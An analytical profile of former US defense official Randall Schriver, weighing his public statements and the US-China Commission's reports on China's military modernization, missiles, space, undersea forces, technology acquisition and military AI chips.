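# Randall Schriver on China's military modernization, emerging technology and military AI

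## Who is Randall Schriver, and whose views do his statements express?

Randall Schriver is a former US defense official who has worked on China and Taiwan, in and out of government, since the 1990s. He ran the Pentagon's policy office for the Indo-Pacific in 2018 and 2019, and he chaired the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (the Commission), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, for its 2026 report. Both posts made him a prominent public commentator on the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. They also make it hard to cite him for his own views, because much of what circulates under his name is the position of an institution he spoke for or a text he approved along with other commissioners. His own remarks on artificial intelligence (AI) appear to be few and short.

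### Career and interests

According to his official biography, the U.S.-China Commission's *Hon. Randall Schriver, Chair, 2026 Report Cycle*, Schriver was an active-duty Navy intelligence officer from 1989 to 1991 and then spent nine years in the reserves, with service as an attaché at the US embassies in Beijing and Ulaanbaatar. He worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense from 1994 to 1998, for part of that time as the senior official in charge of US relations with the PLA and military ties with Taiwan. At the State Department, he was chief of staff to the deputy secretary from 2001 to 2003 and then a deputy assistant secretary whose portfolio included China and Taiwan.

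While out of government, Schriver became one of five founding partners of Armitage International, a consulting firm for international business development. According to the Institute for Indo-Pacific Security's *Who we are*, he and Mark Stokes, a retired Air Force lieutenant colonel, also launched a think tank, the Project 2049 Institute, in 2008 to study security in Asia.

Schriver's views on the PLA carry weight mainly because he was assistant secretary of defense for Indo-Pacific security affairs in the first Trump administration. He served from 8 January 2018 to 31 December 2019, according to the Institute for Indo-Pacific Security's *Randall G. Schriver*. He led a staff of nearly a hundred and was the defense secretary's principal adviser on the region. Days after he left, the Project 2049 Institute (2020) announced his return as chairman, succeeding Richard Armitage. He still chairs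 the organization, which became the Institute for Indo-Pacific Security on 30 April 2025. Its stated mission is to develop strategy for how the United States must "compete, and win" against China. Because this is an advocacy mission, its chairman is likely to come to the evidence with a settled view of the contest.

Schriver holds a Republican seat on the Commission, and his member entry is dated January 2022. Mitch McConnell, then the Senate Republican leader, reappointed him for a term to the end of 2025, and McConnell's successor, John Thune, has extended it to the end of 2027. Schriver was vice chair for the 2025 report and had become chair by 5 January 2026, when the U.S.-China Commission (2026) welcomed a new member.

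Schriver has also been a partner in a firm called Pacific Solutions LLC since at least March 2021, when the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) published a biography of him, and the Commission's biography still lists the partnership. Freedom House's undated *The Honorable Randall G. Schriver* calls him the firm's "strategic advisor", which may be a looser tie. If the firm advised arms makers or companies with business in Taiwan, he would have a commercial stake in how seriously Washington takes the PLA, but none of these biographies describes what it does or who its clients are. He also sits on the board of the US-Taiwan Business Council. Such outside ties are common among commissioners. For example, Mike Kuiken, the Democratic appointee who served as vice chair in 2026, is on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, according to the U.S.-China Commission's *Commission Members*.

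### The PLA and the two institutions that assess it

The PLA answers to the Chinese Communist Party. Its four services are the army, navy, air force and rocket force (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, *Peace Disease*, 2026). China put space and cyber operations under a single Strategic Support Force as part of reforms that began in 2015, and has since split it into separate forces for information support, cyberspace and aerospace (Bresnick, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, 2024).

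Two US government publications contain most of the official assessments that people connect with Schriver. One is the China Military Power Report, the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on China's military. Congress has required it, in classified and unclassified versions, since the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2000. Executive-branch officials write it and the department clears it, without a vote or published dissent. The public version includes little of the intelligence behind the Pentagon's judgments, so outsiders can compare editions but can seldom check a particular claim. Noury (2025) reported in *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* that the Pentagon called China's recent buildup "historic" in the December 2025 edition. Schriver held the Indo-Pacific portfolio when the 2018 and 2019 editions came out, and he briefed reporters on the 2019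 edition.

Congress created the U.S.-China Commission in October 2000 to report on the national security implications of trade and economic ties with China. Its *Charter* provides for 12 seats, and each of the four party leaders in the House and Senate fills three. Members serve terms of about two years and choose their own chair and vice chair. The chair calls the meetings but has one vote, like every other member. Congress has also directed the Commission to cover the PLA's strategy, doctrine, budgets, command structure and modernization, along with Chinese cyber operations.

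The U.S.-China Commission bases its findings on studies by staff and outside contractors and on testimony at public hearings. For the 2025 report, it held six hearings, heard 50 expert witnesses, and received classified briefings from the military and the intelligence agencies, according to its *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025). Commissioners also travel. In July 2026, Schriver and Kuiken led a delegation to Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou, the Commission's first visit to China since 2019. They discussed AI, among other subjects, with Chinese officials, think tanks and companies, as Li (2026) reported in *US congressional group plans annual visits to China after trade trip*. At the end of each cycle, the commissioners vote on a text and send it to Congress with nonbinding recommendations.

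The U.S.-China Commission published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on 18 November 2026. One of its ten chapters covers undersea competition, and another covers China's bid to control the chips and models that make up AI. The report makes 30 recommendations, including security reviews for some uses of Chinese AI models in the United States, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026).

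The Commission shows outsiders far more of how it reaches its conclusions than the Pentagon does. It posts hearing transcripts and written testimony, and names the people who approved the text on the front pages. But Congress asked it to look for national security implications, so it is not set up to find that a Chinese program matters little to the United States. It can also draw on the Pentagon and the Central Intelligence Agency for information. When the Commission and the China Military Power Report agree about a missile or a submarine, both may be relying on the same intelligence, which would make their agreement weaker confirmation than it looks.

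### Mechanized, informatized, intelligentized

Chinese military writers divide the PLA's modernization into three stages, and US officials have adopted their terms. Mechanization means equipping the force with engines, armor, aircraft and modern guns. Informatization means networking sensors and computers to direct precision weapons. Intelligentization means building AI into weapons, command, targeting and logistics.

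Suppose the PLA wants to sink a warship 1,000 kilometers off the Chinese coast, moving at 30 knots (about 56 kilometers an hour). A mechanized force has to send something out to look for it, such as a patrol plane. The crew finds the ship on radar and radios its position, officers mark it on a chart, and bombers set off. If the bombers take two hours to get there, the ship may be anywhere within about 110 kilometers of the mark and has to be found again.

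An informatized force shortens the delay. Satellites, drones and long-range radars send readings over a data network to a command post, which keeps a running track of the ship. A missile unit on the mainland fires using that track, and the missile receives corrections in flight before its own seeker guides it in. If the missile arrives 15 minutes after the last good fix, the ship has moved at most 14 kilometers. Analysts still have to decide which of several hundred radar returns is the warship, and commanders still have to match a weapon to it.

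In an intelligentized force, software does much of that sorting. Machine-learning models go through satellite images as they arrive, separate the warship from tankers and fishing boats, predict its course and propose which launcher should fire. Software on board the missile may be able to tell the ship from a decoy after jamming has cut the data link. Chinese work in these areas includes machine learning for remote sensing, AI for target recognition, and neural networks to guide missiles and hypersonic glide vehicles (maneuvering weapons that travel at more than five times the speed of sound), according to Bresnick. An intelligentized force could either require a human to approve the shot or allow the system to fire without approval.

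The PLA is working on all three stages at once. In a 2017 speech, Xi Jinping, China's leader, told it to achieve basic mechanization and make progress on informatization by 2020, and urged it to speed up intelligentization. China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 called for the "integrated development" of all three. So a single Chinese strike on a ship might combine a 1990s airframe, a modern data link and some AI in the image analysis.

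The labels are also imprecise. Bresnick found that, as of mid-2024, the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, and he judged that its definitions of both later stages were deliberately vague. There is no agreed test for when an army has become intelligentized, so an American official's statement that the PLA is moving toward that stage could be true even if the PLA had very little working AI in the field.

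### Three kinds of evidence

The only evidence of Schriver's views on these subjects comes from his own answers and articles, statements he prepared for an institution, and reports he approved with others. These sources differ considerably in how much they reveal about what he thinks.

A jointly approved report reveals the least about Schriver's own views. In its 2025 report, the U.S.-China Commission wrote that China was pouring resources into AI and quantum computing, technologies that could accelerate its military and intelligence capabilities. All 12 members voted for the report, including Schriver as vice chair. His vote shows that he found the report acceptable as a whole, but not that he wrote the sentence about AI, thought it important, or would have chosen such mild wording himself. Unanimous approval requires compromise on wording. In *Opening Statement of Chair Reva Price*, Price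 (2025) thanked her colleagues for the "dedication, discernment, and collegiality" that consensus on legislative proposals requires, which implies that they negotiated. For a claim like the one about AI, it is accurate to say that the Commission found it and Schriver concurred.

Prepared statements are somewhat better evidence of his own views, because he spoke the words alone and in public. On 2 March 2026 he opened a Commission hearing on undersea competition. Schriver (2026), in *Opening Statement of Chair Hon. Randall Schriver*, said that China was investing heavily in submarines, unmanned underwater vehicles, seabed sensors and ocean mapping, and that the United States "retains significant advantages in the undersea domain" which would erode without upkeep. It is reasonable to suppose that he believes this. But a chair's opening statement is meant to frame the hearing for commissioners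 of both parties before any witness has spoken, and nobody questions the chair afterward about doubts or qualifications.

The emphasis in such statements is easy to misread. When the Commission released its 2025 report, Price and Schriver spoke one after the other. Price covered industrial policy, supply chains and scam centers, and Schriver covered the PLA, space, and China's ties with Russia, Iran and North Korea. In *Opening Statement of Vice Chair Randy Schriver*, Schriver (2025) named landing barges, a very large amphibious assault ship and hypersonic anti-ship missiles as examples of new Chinese capabilities, and did not mention AI. He may rank AI below ships and missiles, or he may have had only a few minutes and chosen examples an audience could picture.

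Schriver's answers to questions and the articles under his own byline are the best evidence of his views, because no panel votes on them and an interviewer can press him. His answers can be hard to attribute, though, when a summary combines them with someone else's. On 5 October 2026, he and Kuiken, one from each party's list of appointees, discussed the China trip with Stephen Orlins, president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. The summary in the U.S.-China Commission's *Search Results* includes China's growing confidence in its global role among "their impressions". This is evidence of Schriver's views only if he made the remark himself, which would have to be checked against a recording.

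The title Schriver is given at an event is a limited guide to whose views he is expressing. At a public conversation at the University of Texas in April 2026, the Clements Center's *The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission at 25* (2026), the hosts billed him as chairman of his institute, although the Commission was the subject and he was its sitting chair. His office matters more for what he said before 2020, during his two years as an assistant secretary. He chose his own words when answering reporters' questions, but he was also speaking for an administration and within its policy, so most of the substance of those answers is official.

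## Where does he think the PLA is strong, and where does it lag?

Schriver gave his fullest public ranking of the PLA's strengths and weaknesses at a Pentagon press briefing on 3 May 2019, the day after the department sent that year's China Military Power Report to Congress. He put missiles first among the strengths and said the PLA still trailed the United States in complex training and in integrating command with intelligence. Assessments from 2025 and 2026 mostly agree with him on both points. But the PLA has made considerable progress since the briefing in hypersonic weapons, space, landing ships and submarines.

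### The 2019 briefing

In *Briefing and Q&A on Military and Security Developments in China*, Schriver (2019) began with prepared remarks summarizing the Defense Department's report. According to the report, China was adding to its stock of DF-26s, ballistic missiles that can carry conventional or nuclear warheads and reach targets in the Western Pacific and Indian Ocean. It had also begun building another aircraft carrier, launched four large cruisers and shown off its J-20 stealth fighter.

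When a reporter asked where the PLA had made the most gains, Schriver named ballistic and cruise missiles, where he saw "tremendous progress". He added that China had invested heavily in "new domains" and listed cyber, space, hypersonics and AI. He said China's official defense budget had grown at close to double-digit rates for almost two decades, and that actual spending might be higher.

Another reporter pointed out that China aimed to have a world-class military only by 2049, and asked whether that put it decades behind. Without giving a number of years, Schriver said the PLA had "niche areas of excellence", such as missiles, and was progressing rapidly in cyber and space. But he said its training was less complex than American training, and it was "not quite there yet" in the sophisticated integration of command and control with intelligence. On hypersonics he mentioned only investment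 and a test, and on AI only investment.

He was also unwilling to infer a capability from hardware alone. When asked whether China now had a nuclear triad, the ability to deliver nuclear weapons from land, sea and air, he said it was heading that way but that a true triad also takes doctrine and training. The Pentagon's report went further on the sea-based part, describing China's four ballistic-missile submarines as the country's first credible nuclear deterrent at sea, according to *The Pentagon Reports* (Erickson, 2019).

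Garamone covered the briefing for the Defense Department's news service in *DOD Official Details Continuing Chinese Military Buildup*. The story reported the missiles, ships and aircraft but left out Schriver's remarks about weaknesses in training and command. Anyone who knows the briefing only from that story would think he was more alarmed than he was.

Schriver had said less about capabilities five weeks earlier, on 27 March, when he testified to the House Armed Services Committee beside Admiral Philip Davidson, then commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific (transcript in *National Security Challenges and U.S. Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific*, 2020). The only Chinese weapons he named in his opening remarks were the anti-ship cruise missiles and long-range air-defense missiles China had placed in the South China Sea. When a member asked whether the United States was ahead of China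 in hypersonics, Schriver said he was not sure he was qualified to give a precise answer. Davidson took most of the technical questions.

### Why good weapons do not make a joint force

Schriver's point about command and training matters because the hardest tasks the PLA might face in a war over Taiwan would require several services to work together. Suppose an American carrier is approaching the island. A Chinese satellite photographs it, an air force patrol plane picks it up on radar, and a submarine hears it, but the rocket force has the missiles that could hit it. Somebody has to recognize that the three reports are of the same ship, decide which is the most recent, make sure that no Chinese vessel is nearby, and get the position to a launcher. If the information takes 40 minutes to go up one service's chain of command and down another's, a ship moving at 30 knots will be 37 kilometers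 from the reported position, a problem that a faster or longer-range missile does little to fix.

Training matters for a similar reason. Firing at a fixed target at a scheduled hour shows that a crew's missile works, but not that four headquarters can share a picture of the battle while an enemy jams their radios and a commander is out of contact. Officers learn to cope with those conditions mainly by practicing them in exercises that are loosely scripted enough for them to fail.

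Some attacks depend much less on this coordination. The PLA can plan a strike on an airfield in Guam years in advance, because the runway does not move, and the rocket force could carry out much of it alone. Hitting ships at sea is harder, and landing an army and keeping it supplied is harder still. A force like the one Schriver described could therefore severely damage American bases in the first hours of a war and still fail to take Taiwan.

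Jones and colleagues reached a similar judgment in November 2026. They expect the PLA to have serious trouble with "dynamic targeting", which means quickly finding and attacking unplanned targets, then working out whether the attack succeeded.

### Missiles and hypersonic weapons

The 2019 ranking has held up best on missiles. A US-Russian treaty had barred both countries from having land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. China never joined, and had built its arsenal largely in that range. Davidson told the House committee that about 93 percent of China's missiles would have violated the treaty. In May, Schriver cited an older estimate of 90 percent.

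Since then the arsenal has grown and shifted toward longer ranges. Lieutenant General James Adams, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, gave Congress new totals in April 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). The table compares them with figures from the Pentagon's 2019 report.

| Land-based missiles | 2019 report | April 2026 testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range ballistic | up to 1,500 | 900 |
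| Medium-range ballistic | 150–450 | 1,300 |
| Intercontinental ballistic | 90 | 400 |
| Ground-launched cruise | 270–540 | 300 |

Adams also counted 550 DF-26s, 50 of them added in 2025. The 2019 ranges are wide and the two sources may count differently, so the smaller changes could mean little, but these differences cannot explain a fourfold rise in intercontinental missiles. The evidence for cruise missiles is weaker. Adams reported that the ground-launched stock fell by 100 in a year, but his figures exclude cruise missiles on ships and aircraft, so they do not show an overall decline.

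Schriver's 2019 comments on hypersonics were cautious and soon out of date. At the May briefing he confirmed that China had tested a hypersonic glide vehicle and said he had no estimate of when it would enter service. Davidson had told the House committee that China could not yet use such weapons in combat but would have an initial capability within a few years. He said they worried him because their flight path makes it hard for existing sensors to track them and for existing interceptors to turn sharply enough to hit them.

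In *Opening Statement*, Schriver (2025), speaking for the Commission as its vice chair, included hypersonic anti-ship missiles among the capabilities that the PLA had introduced in the past year and could use to support an invasion of Taiwan. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that China had 600 hypersonic missiles and would deploy 4,000 by 2035, according to The Washington Times. But a hypersonic missile aimed at a moving warship still needs an up-to-date position from a sensor outside the missile, and Schriver thought the PLA was weak at providing this.

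### Space and cyber

Schriver's language changed most on space. At the 2019 briefing, a reporter said that the defense secretary had recently described China as having an operational anti-satellite missile unit, and asked why the China Military Power Report did not mention it. Schriver refused to discuss "a specific milestone" and said only that China had demonstrated the capability in a past test, which left debris in orbit.

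In November 2025 he called the PLA's space capabilities "a direct threat to U.S. national security". He said they multiply China's combat power and could disrupt American efforts to project power and respond quickly in a crisis. Chinese satellites that locate ships and relay data make the PLA's missiles more useful, while weapons that blind or destroy American satellites would disrupt US forces' communications and navigation.

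Some of the contrast reflects his change of job. In 2019 he was an official answering a question about a particular military unit, and confirming a detail could have revealed intelligence. His refusal was neither a denial nor evidence that he thought the threat was small. In 2025 he was presenting the Commission's report, which he and the other commissioners had just approved. It found that China had deployed several systems able to destroy or disrupt US satellites, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The Commission's collective public finding supported his stronger words, but he still did not say whether the unit he was asked about in 2019 had been operational.

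His remarks on cyber warfare are less detailed. In 2019, he told reporters that China was "very aggressive" in cyberspace and that the threat was persistent, but the question was mostly about stolen technology. When a member at the House hearing asked how the US budget responded to the Strategic Support Force, which then ran China's space and cyber operations, Schriver pointed mainly to higher spending on cyber. He did not describe in either answer what Chinese hackers might do to the United States during a war.

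American officials have since become much more specific. Adams told Congress in 2026 that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had entered the networks of critical US infrastructure, which could allow China to disrupt or destroy essential services in a conflict. This supports Schriver's 2019 judgment that the PLA was making rapid progress in cyber, though secret access is weak evidence of how well an attack would work once defenders were looking for it.

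### Landing ships and submarines

Schriver did not mention landing ships at the 2019 briefing. Erickson noted that the Pentagon's report at the time found "no indication" that China was significantly expanding the landing fleet it would need to assault Taiwan. By November 2025 the new landing barges and the very large assault ship were prominent in Schriver's account of the threat.

This is a real change from 2019, but only in equipment. An invasion fleet would also need air cover, minesweeping, missile support and a steady flow of supplies, at the same time and under attack. Adams testified that the forces China would use against Taiwan were improving, but that Chinese leaders remained unsure whether they were ready to take the island and hold off the United States. Schriver's wording was compatible with that doubt, since he said only that the new equipment "could be used to support" an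 invasion.

He has said more about submarines, and his recent statements show how his view has developed. In his prepared statement of 2 March 2026, Schriver treated the erosion of American advantages as a risk to be avoided, and said that China was investing in systems to operate in the undersea domain and "potentially control" it. In the questions that followed, he recalled training at the Navy's intelligence school with one of the witnesses, Rear Admiral Mike Brookes, when the Chinese navy was "a bit of an afterthought" to the Soviet one. He asked Brookes where the critical gaps in American understanding of the Chinese navy were now.

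Brookes, who commands the Office of Naval Intelligence, told the hearing that China has 60 submarines. He expects about 70 by 2027 and 80 by 2035, with roughly half of the 2035 fleet nuclear-powered (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Part of Your World*, 2026). These forecasts deserve some caution, because the Pentagon's 2019 report projected 65 to 70 submarines by 2020. The more important change may be that, according to Brookes, China is moving to building only nuclear-powered submarines, which can stay submerged for months, whereas diesel-electric boats have to recharge their batteries.

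China is also trying to find American submarines. Brookes and Vice Admiral Richard Seif, who commands the US submarine force, both described a network of seabed sensors called the "Underwater Great Wall". Seif thought it could make American submarines easier to detect in particular chokepoints, but he did not think it would make the ocean transparent.

At the end of the year, in an interview about the report the Commission had published two weeks earlier, Schriver said that the United States still had an undersea edge but that its "decisive advantage" was already eroding (Demarest, 2026, *China "eroding" U.S. military subsea advantage*). He said that Chinese submarines were getting quieter and operating more often in the Indian Ocean, and that China's mapping of the seabed was helping it track submarines. Demarest also reported that the Commission, in its undersea chapter, judged finding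 American submarines to be China's "most immediate undersea priority."

Jones and colleagues focus on the current gap in undersea warfare, while Schriver describes the trend. They call submarine and anti-submarine warfare an "Achilles' heel" for the Chinese navy, which has been slow to develop modern ways of detecting submarines. They also say the navy is working to improve, and Schriver grants that the United States is ahead, so the two accounts don't conflict. Brookes told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China might credibly challenge American dominance under the sea by 2040.

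### Training, command and corruption since 2019

Any judgment on this half of Schriver's ranking, including his own, rests on indirect evidence. Outsiders can count missiles and photograph ships, but they have no comparable way to measure how well a headquarters works, and the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979. Erickson observed that the Pentagon's China reports are usually strong on concrete numbers but seldom offer unique insight into qualitative subjects such as doctrine.

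Most of that evidence still supports Schriver's view. Heath (2025), in *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness*, accepted that the PLA has impressive weapons but called its ability to turn them into combat power "far from proven". Heath attributes this to the PLA existing mainly to keep the Communist Party in power. Jones and colleagues expect the PLA's reforms, including permanent joint commands, to improve its joint operations, but they still expect it to struggle with such operations in a major war.

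Jones and colleagues deliberately looked for weaknesses, to balance studies that dwell on strengths. They drew partly on interviews with military personnel from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who have dealt with the PLA directly. These personnel see how Chinese crews handle ships and aircraft, but much less of how Chinese commanders coordinate.

Other specialists give the PLA more credit. *Is China's military as strong as it looks?* (Culver, Czin and Hass, 2026) describes a dramatic transformation into a technologically advanced and highly lethal force. The title of Tirk's *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) is a direct reply to the idea that the PLA chiefly guards party rule. According to *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026), the Pentagon concluded in December 2025 that China was still making progress toward its 2027 goals for a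 Taiwan conflict despite purges of senior officers. This is consistent with what Schriver said in 2019, because a force can become far more dangerous and still coordinate less well than the American one.

Corruption complicates his judgment more. He did not mention it at the briefing, where he cited a new Chinese training outline that called for realistic, joint exercises. Jones and colleagues list falsified training certifications and proficiency reports among the ways corruption could weaken the PLA in combat. If this falsification is widespread, Chinese records of more demanding exercises are weak evidence that units have become more skilled, and the PLA's own leaders may not know how good their forces are.

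Schriver's phrase "not quite there yet" also suggests that practice will close the gap, but practice may not fix some of the PLA's problems. Its units have both a military commander and a political commissar, an arrangement that Jones and colleagues think could slow decisions and discourage initiative in wartime. Party leaders regard the arrangement as a strength because it keeps the army under their control, so they have little reason to give it up.

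## What has he said about military AI and intelligentized warfare?

Schriver has said very little in public about military AI, mostly in questions to other people. He mentioned AI as one item in a list at his 2019 briefing and asked several witnesses about it at a Commission hearing in 2024. These remarks and his prepared statements of November 2025 and March 2026 contain no known explanation of intelligentized warfare. The detailed claims about Chinese military AI that appear alongside his name come from the Commission's 2026 report, published while he was chairman.

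### His questions at the 2024 hearing

His longest remarks on AI are in *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), the transcript of a U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission hearing held on 1 February 2024. One panel dealt with the PLA's use of AI and quantum technology. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the panel that small improvements from AI could together shift the military balance.

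Schriver replied that the stakes struck him as "very high". He said it would be difficult to track some of China's progress from concept, through research, to a capability that units use when training for a particular contingency. This is his most substantive known comment on military AI. He was similarly cautious in 2019 about China's nuclear triad, when he wanted to see doctrine and training as well as hardware.

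Schriver also asked Stokes what the "bold action" he had recommended to constrain China's military AI would involve. Stokes pointed to the controls on advanced chips that the United States had introduced in October 2022. He supported them but thought they had gaps, because China could still buy chips on black and gray markets or rent computing power through the cloud. He added that a fuller policy would have to consider open-source algorithms, data and talent.

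Schriver also asked Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, whether social media companies could easily identify AI-generated content. Beauchamp-Mustafaga said such content was much easier to produce than to detect. Schriver still thought labeling might be "low hanging fruit" if the technology allowed it.

In the afternoon, he asked Ngor Luong, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whether her proposal to restrict American investment in Chinese military AI would have an impact or was "just the right thing to do." Luong said that American investors supplied only a small part of the money, but that policymakers worried more about the expertise and contacts they also brought. He asked another witness what it would look like if China were "wildly successful" in combining AI with biotechnology. She mentioned the potential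 for misuse but talked mostly about supply chains for industrial chemicals.

Schriver's question about investment sounds skeptical, but it may not reflect his own view, since he may only have wanted Luong's answer on the record. He was more open about his purpose that morning, when he asked whether any Chinese company could guarantee the security of personal data. The witness suggested that a company's staff would hand over the data if PLA officers came to the office and asked for it, and Schriver said this was the point he had "wanted to draw out".

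He does not appear to have discussed AI safety, or whether a human should have to approve an AI-assisted attack, in these exchanges, the 2019 briefing or the two later statements. Another commissioner, Aaron Friedberg, asked the military panel whether Chinese writers discuss the dangers of autonomous weapons. Stokes said that Chinese experts recognize that an uncrewed vehicle could start an unintended crisis.

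### Talking to China about AI

Schriver came closest to discussing AI safety when he asked about diplomacy. Stokes and Beauchamp-Mustafaga had both recommended talking to China about military AI. Schriver wanted to know what to expect from a government that still called its spy balloon a weather balloon, even though it knew the United States had shot it down and recovered it.

Stokes thought the two sides could start by explaining what risks they saw, and perhaps share some information about how they test weapons or which parts of their nuclear command systems would include AI. He thought an arms control agreement with verification was "miles, perhaps even decades away", partly because of the distrust Schriver had described and partly because it is technically hard to verify what an AI system does.

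In July 2026, Schriver led a U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission delegation to China. The Commission's press release, *U.S.-China Commission Departs for Fact-Finding Trip to China* (2026), lists AI and robotics among the industries whose leaders the delegation had asked to meet. In it, Schriver said the group was traveling to understand the relationship with China, not "to reset" it.

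After the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's trip to China, Schriver said the delegation had gone "to test our analysis against the ground truth" and had done so in several areas. He also said he welcomed his hosts' disagreements with the Commission's work. The Commission's *U.S.-China Commission Returns from Fact-Finding Trip to China* (2026) quotes him but does not say whether anything he heard about AI changed his mind. Kuiken, his vice chair, said the group did not get many of the meetings it wanted, including some with leading technology companies. The trip was therefore a limited test of the Commission's views on Chinese AI.

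### How China acquires technology

Schriver has said much more about how the PLA gets its technology. At the 2019 briefing, he described four ways it does so, in prepared remarks that set out the Pentagon's position.

Civil-military integration, which later US documents usually call military-civil fusion, draws civilian companies and research into defense work. Schriver said China's leaders, seeking efficiency, innovation and growth, were giving the civilian sector incentives to enter the defense market. For example, a company whose software reads license plates for parking garages might win a contract to identify military vehicles in drone footage. The Pentagon also recruits commercial technology firms, but American officials object to China's policy mainly because it makes it hard to sell to Chinese companies, or do research with them, without the risk of helping the PLA.

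The other three routes bring in technology from abroad. In cyber theft, hackers copy designs from a foreign company's network. In targeted investment, a Chinese buyer takes a stake in a foreign firm and may gain access to its engineers and plans. Schriver also said China exploits private Chinese nationals' access to foreign military technology, which they might gain as employees or visiting researchers. He named aviation and anti-submarine warfare as targets for 2018 and did not connect any of these methods with AI.

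In June 2026, witnesses made that connection before the House Select Committee on China, saying that Chinese economic espionage was now aimed at AI, according to Magnier (2026) in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*. Others at the hearing cautioned against broad anti-China measures. This caution applies most to the route through private citizens, because very few Chinese nationals working in foreign laboratories are passing on secrets, and treating them all as suspects would harm many innocent people.

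The same committee reported in November that China was acquiring advanced chip technology through legal purchases, smuggling networks and large-scale fraud, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial* (2026).

Civil-military integration may be harder than Schriver's summary suggested. Luong told him in 2024 that there is a pathway for moving commercial AI into military use, but that developers have to adapt the system with military data, which takes time. She also described government funds that put in the first 20 to 30 percent to attract private money into fields such as AI. But much of the remaining money comes from state-owned companies and banks, and the funds suffer from corruption and waste.

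Schriver still emphasizes the overlap between civilian and military work. In his March 2026 statement on undersea competition, he said that many of China's new systems had "clear dual-use applications", which blurred the line between civilian research and military preparation.

### His answer to American companies

At the 2019 briefing, a reporter pointed out that some companies the Pentagon wanted as suppliers also wanted access to the Chinese market, and asked whether they had to choose. Schriver said the department wanted companies to know where they might be vulnerable and to understand that there could be "potential trade-offs" if they also wanted defense work. Companies could then weigh the pros and cons themselves, he said. He did not say they had to choose, but he said they might face specific decisions "at some point."

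This answer gave companies very little guidance, because he did not say which kinds of business in China would make a company lose a contract, or who would decide. As a serving official, he may have had no settled policy to announce.

He seemed less patient with commercial objections in 2024. When a former Commerce Department official complained that industry resists the cost of security rules while accepting that of environmental rules, he asked whether security was the only field where the United States worried so much about compliance costs. He cited disability law as another area where companies simply comply.

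### Nvidia chips in the 2026 report

Schriver himself has said far less about military AI than the Commission does in its 2026 report, which includes a chapter on AI titled "Silicon to Sovereignty". The report presents the findings of the Commission as a whole.

According to Stan (2026), in *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*, the report's main military finding is that China is trying to get around US export controls to obtain the advanced chips its "intelligentization drive" depends on. Chips from the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon still lag behind those of their American rivals, Nvidia and AMD. China also trails in high-end chipmaking, memory, chipmaking tools and software to match CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. The Commission called the resulting gap in computing power "substantial" and attributed it largely to export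 controls.

In its account of the report, *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告*, the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026) said that procurement records from 2019 to 2025 show PLA-linked bodies repeatedly seeking Nvidia's A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips for uses including cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development. It also said that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is under US sanctions, had recently obtained H200 chips and rented computing power.

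These uses are broader than some headlines suggested. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) said the chips were for AI-enabled weapons. But scientists have long used supercomputers for nuclear simulation, which lets them study warheads without exploding them, and "AI development" could mean anything from target recognition to sorting personnel files.

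The Commission's explanation for the compute gap is plausible, though incomplete. Export controls limit how many Nvidia chips China can buy, and controls on chipmaking tools make it harder for Huawei to produce substitutes. But part of the gap is older than the 2022 controls. For example, programmers had already spent years writing software for Nvidia's CUDA platform, and a rival chip is less useful if that software runs poorly on it.

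The controls can also be effective even if Chinese firms still have access to some chips. The Commission found that Chinese firms had used Nvidia chips remotely through data centers in countries such as Malaysia, much as Stokes had warned Schriver in 2024. The Commerce Department issued rules to close this loophole the week the report came out. Nvidia could also sell some chips to China legally, and Stan reported that the company sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed data-center chips there in the third quarter of 2026, before it stopped shipping them.

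### What a procurement notice proves

Procurement notices are useful evidence because the people who write them have no reason to impress or frighten Americans. If a PLA research institute advertises for a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips to run simulations, that is good evidence that it wanted that model on that date, for at least that purpose. If the institute knew that Chinese chips were available and still asked for Nvidia's, the notice also supports the Commission's view that the Chinese chips were not good enough.

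The notice does not prove that anyone supplied the server. An award notice would be better evidence because it names a winning bidder, but the bidder might still fail to deliver. Even a delivery would not show that the institute built anything that works, or that a combat unit ever used it. The sample is also skewed, since the PLA is unlikely to advertise its most secret projects, and a university with military ties may be buying chips for civilian research.

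The records begin in 2019, three years before the United States restricted advanced AI chips, so some of the earlier requests may have been for chips that China could buy lawfully. The purchase by Northwestern Polytechnical University is harder to explain this way, because it was recent and the university was under sanctions. It also fits with a March 2026 Reuters report, included in a Hoover Institution reading list, that Chinese universities with military links had bought servers containing restricted AI chips.

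The number of chips matters more than any single purchase. Eight advanced chips are plenty to train a small program that recognizes ships in satellite images, but developers of the largest language models use tens of thousands. The compute gap could therefore seriously hold back Chinese companies that train models that large but make little difference to many of the PLA's uses of AI.

Large collections of notices are better for showing what the PLA is interested in. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a CSET study of thousands of public PLA procurement documents. The study found that the PLA was trying to adopt AI in areas including command and control, communications and cyber operations. Perry World House calls this "unusually direct evidence" of what the PLA's investment looks like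 in practice. But if the Commission relied on the same notices, its report and the CSET study do not independently confirm each other.

### From research to use

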